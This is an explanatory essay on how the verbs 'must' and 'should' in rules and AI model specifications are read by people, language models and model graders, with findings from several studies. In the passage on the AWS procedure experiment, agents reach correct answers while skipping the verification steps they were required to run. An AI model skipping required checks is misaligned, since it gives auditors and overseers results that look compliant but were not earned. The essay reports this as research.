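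Readers understand some wording conventions better than others. Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-informed language*, tested two ways to show that a claim about a drug rests on weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The first is to write that the drug "is associated with" longer life instead of "causes" it. Only 48.5% of the 1,620 doctors and medical students surveyed ranked that wording below "causes". The second is to write that the drug "could" improve life expectancy, which 87.3% ranked correctly. "Could" sounds weaker than "causes" in ordinary speech, but readers have to know the convention to see much difference between "is associated with" and "causes".

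If the same holds for rules, people who skip the preamble will understand a term as defined only if the definition follows ordinary usage. Using "must" for an absolute duty is therefore safe, but grouping "should" with "may", as the ABA did in 2007, is riskier.

Griebenow and colleagues also asked doctors how they would act on a recommendation explicitly labelled strong or weak. If it was strong, 87.3% would give the treatment to every eligible patient. If it was weak, 8.6% would do so, 47.2% would treat selected patients and 44.1% would only consider the treatment. Asked how many of 100 eligible patients they would treat, doctors gave an average of 88 for the strong recommendation and 46 for the weak one. Their estimates varied much more for the weak recommendation, and a quarter of respondents couldn't give a number for it.

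This test used labels rather than verbs, so better verbs alone probably wouldn't remove the disagreement. Some of the disagreement may not be a fault, because a weak recommendation leaves the decision to the doctor, and doctors with different patients will reasonably decide differently. But that makes it hard to tell whether a particular doctor, judge or model followed the recommendation.

### Following the rule

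None of these surveys recorded what people did when a real rule applied to them. A review of guideline methods, *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, cites a study in which Dutch general practitioners followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time. Part of that gap may exist because writers find it easier to be clear about treatments that are easy to give. But the review also cites an experiment using descriptions of patients with back pain, in which specific guidelines led to more appropriate test orders and fewer inappropriate ones than vague guidelines did.

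The review's example of a vague recommendation is that patients "should be offered the intervention if clinically appropriate". Changing "should" to "must" wouldn't help a doctor work out when the intervention is appropriate.

*Validation, visibility, vagueness and variation*, an assessment of guidelines on antibiotics for cattle and sheep, reports a claim by the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons, a British regulator, that replacing "should" with "must" in its conduct code was the key change of language for giving clearer direction. The ABA made a similar change to its own conduct code in 1990. The claim is the regulator's own account of its work, not a measurement.

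One of the livestock guidelines, written without an agreed scale of strength, advises that preventive antibiotics ideally "should not be used, and should certainly not be used routinely". The writer evidently wanted two strengths of "should not" and had to add "certainly" to express the stronger one.

### What a verb does to a language model's judgment

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether language models classify any sentence containing a verb of obligation as an obligation. They used two main sets of 445 sentences. In the first set, the speaker's role implies a duty, as when a laboratory technician says that he keeps samples sealed until testing. The second set describes everyday acts that nobody is obliged to do, such as putting extra protein powder in a daughter's shake after her run. They added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to each sentence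 and prompted seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, to answer 1 if the sentence was deontic and 0 if it wasn't.

Without a verb, the models almost never found an obligation in the everyday sentences. With one, they usually did:

| Verb added | Role-based sentences judged obligations | Everyday sentences judged obligations |
|---|---|---|
| must | 98% | 86% |
| ought to | 100% | 83% |
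| should | 98% | 79% |
| have to | 95% | 64% |

These figures are averages across the models. Park and colleagues write in their abstract that models judge over 90% of everyday scenarios to be obligations, but in their comparison of six models, only GPT-4o and its smaller version exceed 90%. The smallest Llama model reached 54%.

"Must" and "should" are seven points apart, a small gap for words that the 1990 drafters used to separate a duty from advice. Surprisingly, "have to" had the least effect on the models, although linguists class it with "must" as a strong verb. Perhaps that is because people so often use it for necessity that comes from circumstances, as in "I have to catch a train".

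The result doesn't prove that the models treat "must" and "should" as equally strong, though. Linguists call both verbs deontic, so a model that answers 1 for each may be right. Park and colleagues partly dealt with this by also asking whether each sentence "mandates compliance in all cases". On that question, GPT-4o, its smaller version and a model from the Korean company LG gave almost no everyday sentence a 1, with or without a deontic verb. The other models still gave more 1s when a deontic verb was present. So some models can distinguish a sentence that sounds like a duty from one that binds without exception, but only when the question is about that difference. The stricter question matters more to a company writing a specification.

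### Models compared with people

People also react to the verb. Park and colleagues showed 100 university-educated people five pairs of sentences each, with the sentences in a pair differing only in whether they contained "must", and asked how far each sentence implied an obligation. For the everyday sentences, adding "must" raised people's average rating from 1.90 to 3.33 out of 5, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. The low scores aren't strictly comparable, because people used a scale that began at 1 and GPT-4o's scores go below 1. The high scores are comparable enough to show that GPT-4o was surer than people were that "must" created a duty.

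GPT-4o's ratings also varied far less than people's. Some people evidently read a sentence like "I must play with the boy's cars" as a statement of duty and others as a figure of speech, but GPT-4o gave nearly every such sentence the top score.

GPT-4o made the opposite error with role-based sentences. When there was no modal verb, people rated the sentences' obligation at 3.11 on average, and GPT-4o rated it at 0.30. A person who hears that a technician keeps samples sealed knows that he is supposed to. GPT-4o mostly treated such a sentence as a report of what he does. That literal reading is hard to call wrong, but specifications leave many duties unstated, and a model that relies on modal verbs to recognise duties may miss them.

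It is debatable whether all of this counts as "bias". Someone who says "I must say good-bye to my kids every day" is, in a sense, claiming an obligation, even if no law or moral rule imposes it. The stronger evidence of bias is that context mattered little. Park and colleagues also replaced the verbs with "recommend", "want", "consider", "suggest" and "encourage", and the models then found far fewer obligations. GPT-4o had found an obligation in every sentence of both sets and now found none, while Llama's larger model fell from 97% to 5% on the role-based sentences. The replacement sometimes changes more than the strength of the sentence, since a technician who "encourages" keeping samples sealed is talking about other people's work. Even so, a drafter who wants a model to treat something as advice would probably do better with "we recommend" than with "should".

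The verb mattered much less when the models had to apply an obligation. Park and colleagues wrote 110 scenarios in which something prevents a person from doing what she is obliged to do. In one, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank on Saturday, but a family emergency calls her out of town that morning. The researchers asked the models whether the person still had to keep her commitment. Adding "must" changed the answers only slightly, and not consistently in one direction. Given a concrete conflict, the models apparently based their answers on the situation instead of the verb.

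### Worked examples as a remedy

To reduce the models' reliance on the verb, Park and colleagues put a few labelled sentences in the prompt before the sentence to be judged. For the everyday set, every labelled sentence contained a verb of obligation, so the verb alone didn't indicate the label. "Employees must follow safety protocols in the laboratory" had the label 1, and "Employees have to relax and watch a movie tonight!" had the label 0. The fullest version of the prompt had two examples of each kind and told the model to explain its reasoning.

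With no examples, six of the models classified an average of 88% of the everyday sentences as obligations. That share fell to 48% with one example of each kind, 41% with two of each, and 28% with two of each plus reasoning. For the role-based sentences, the average was 95% both with no examples and with two of each plus reasoning. On the everyday sentences, GPT-4o's share fell from 62% to 8%, and the larger Llama model's fell from 98% to 19%. The smaller GPT-4o still classified half of them as obligations.

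Those averages leave out LG's model, whose results are in the paper's appendix. With the full remedy, it judged only 44% of the role-based sentences to be obligations, down from 99%, so the remedy made it miss real obligations as well as reject false ones. Reasoning without examples was unreliable too. The smaller GPT-4o still found an obligation in at least 94% of the everyday sentences, and several other models gave so many unusable answers that Park and colleagues dropped them from the comparison.

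Four short example sentences changed how most of the models read a common English verb, so drafters might get the same effect by adding a few examples to a definition. OpenAI's Model Spec already teaches mainly by example, and it could include pairs of answers that show the difference between "must" and "should". However, Park and colleagues didn't test a written definition, and their examples taught the models to separate duties from non-duties, which is a coarser distinction than that between a stronger and a weaker rule.

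The study has limits that matter for today's systems. It measures how models classify sentences, but a model can label a rule correctly and then break it. It tested models from 2024 on short English sentences. In a further test, some models relied less on the verb as the everyday prompts grew longer, and a specification is many times longer than any of those prompts.

*The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026), a preprint still under review, compares the verbs of obligation that people and newer models write. It counts them in millions of words, including answers from GPT-5 and ten other models to requests for personal advice. The models used "should", "have to" and "had to" less often than people did, but in instructions and answers to questions they used "need to" at least as often. Hart and colleagues think this reflects the formal prose in the models' training data. The counts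 don't show how a model interprets a rule, but they are a reason for companies to be careful when a model drafts their rules, because it may not choose the verb a person would use for the same strength of obligation.

### Do capital letters make a model comply?

An experiment at Amazon Web Services comes closer to measuring obedience. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave AI agents step-by-step business procedures, such as checking a corporate customer's identity or classifying dangerous goods, and recorded which tools the agents used and whether they reached the right answer. Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures with the key words defined in RFC 2119, the internet engineers' standard. For example, they changed a plain instruction to calculate a safety score into a statement that the agent "MUST" call one particular tool.

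A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek completed 61% of the tasks correctly with the original procedures and 83% with the rewritten ones. In early experiments, adding the key words alone had produced a negligible improvement, though Schabert and Peters give no figures. The successful version also named the exact tool for each step, set numerical thresholds for decisions, and said what to do in unusual cases. Precision seems to have mattered most, as it did for the Dutch doctors. But Schabert and Peters didn't test the precise procedures with ordinary verbs, so the key words may have helped once the steps were clear.

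As a side effect of the rewritten procedures, the share of correct answers that DeepSeek reached without properly following the procedure rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. On one set of tasks, checks on business customers, four models each skipped the prescribed verification in 31% to 49% of their correct answers, even though the prompt contained the full procedure, with its capitalised "MUST". A bank's auditor would call those answers failures because the models hadn't run the required checks.

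Schabert and Peters reduced the problem with software that gave the agent one step at a time and released the next only after the agent reported that it had finished. On the customer checks, the share of correct answers that skipped the procedure fell to between 0% and 8%. They acknowledge that some of this improvement is built into the method. The three more capable models were slightly less accurate when they couldn't look ahead, by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points, but the smallest model did better.

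As in the federal courts, an outside check achieved something that the wording had not. The experiment doesn't show whether models obey "should" less often than "must", because Schabert and Peters did not compare the two.

### Where graders disagree

Companies also use models to grade other models' answers, so it matters whether two graders reading the same rule reach the same verdict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing exactly what a user asks and giving sound business advice. They sent the requests to twelve models, and the models' responses differed substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

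Three models from different companies graded the answers of five OpenAI models against the April 2025 edition of the Model Spec. In a random sample of requests, all five OpenAI models broke the Spec 1.1% of the time. Among the requests on which they disagreed most sharply with one another, all five broke it 9.7% of the time. When five models trained on the same document answer differently and all break its rules, the problem may well be in the document.

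The graders also disagreed with each other. Claude Sonnet 4 found problems in 48.1% of 5,000 answers, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found them in about 36%. On average, two graders agreed on about 72% of answers. If they had flagged answers at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on about 52%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, which statisticians usually describe as moderate.

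Zhang and colleagues trace the disagreements to three sources. Some principles conflict. For example, a request for risky information might come from an honest researcher, so refusing breaks the rule on assuming good intentions and answering breaks a safety rule. Other principles are vague, like the one on keeping an objective point of view, since people disagree about what counts as objective. Elsewhere, the Spec lacks detail. They give examples of each source but don't count how many disagreements it causes, so we can't tell whether conflicts or vagueness cause more.

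Their examples suggest that verbs rarely cause the problem. One user asked for a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change. Claude Sonnet 4 objected to the answer because leaving out established science sacrificed accuracy, while o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false. The models disagreed about what being factual covers, and "must be factual" would not have settled that. Stronger verbs would make such clashes worse, since nobody can obey two "musts" that conflict.

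Defined verbs would help where rules lack detail. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence from household items, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways for her to protect herself and others only refused, but the graders passed every answer. If the rules had said that models "must" refuse and "should" offer alternatives, with a separate penalty for breaking each rule, the graders could have told the better answers from the worse ones.

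A second study kept the rules' wording fixed. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) reworded 56 principles from an earlier version of Claude's constitution as rules. For example, guidance to prefer the answer that most encourages freedom and equality became "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Five models then judged whether answers from 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85%. Readers treat "must" as the clearest of the verbs, but it didn't produce agreement here because it was unclear what the rest of the sentence required.

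He and colleagues measured the disagreement by entropy, the sum of −P log P over the possible verdicts, where P is the share of judges who gave each one. Entropy is zero when all five judges agree. If they can only answer yes or no, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 bits and a three-to-two split gives 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. He and colleagues then gave all five judges the same instruction for reading the rules, such as to read them narrowly, by the text alone, or broadly, by their purpose. They tested twelve such instructions, adapted from the methods lawyers use to interpret statutes, on the five most disputed rules. The judges generally disagreed most when they had no instruction, though for the rule about humanity's benefit only a few of the instructions reduced disagreement. He and colleagues also report that rewriting ambiguous rules made the judges more consistent.

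A definition of "should" is an instruction of this kind, but it concerns how strongly a rule binds, while the twelve instructions they tested concern how much a rule covers.

### An experiment on the verb alone

Their method would need few changes for a direct test. A researcher could write the Model Spec's rule against gratuitous abuse with "must not" and with "should not", each with and without a definition of the verb, keeping the other words the same. The researcher would then give all four versions to the same models and graders.

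The test would need two kinds of conversation. In most, the rule would plainly apply, as with the user who complains about a slow coworker. In others, there would be a good but unstated reason to depart from it, such as a user practising her replies to a rude customer before her first shift in a shop. If the definitions worked and "should not" had the auditors' meaning, models with that version would follow the rule in the first kind of conversation and sometimes depart from it in the second, while models with "must not" would follow it in both. If the models behaved the same way under all four versions, the company could skip defining the verbs for them, though it might still want definitions for its labellers.
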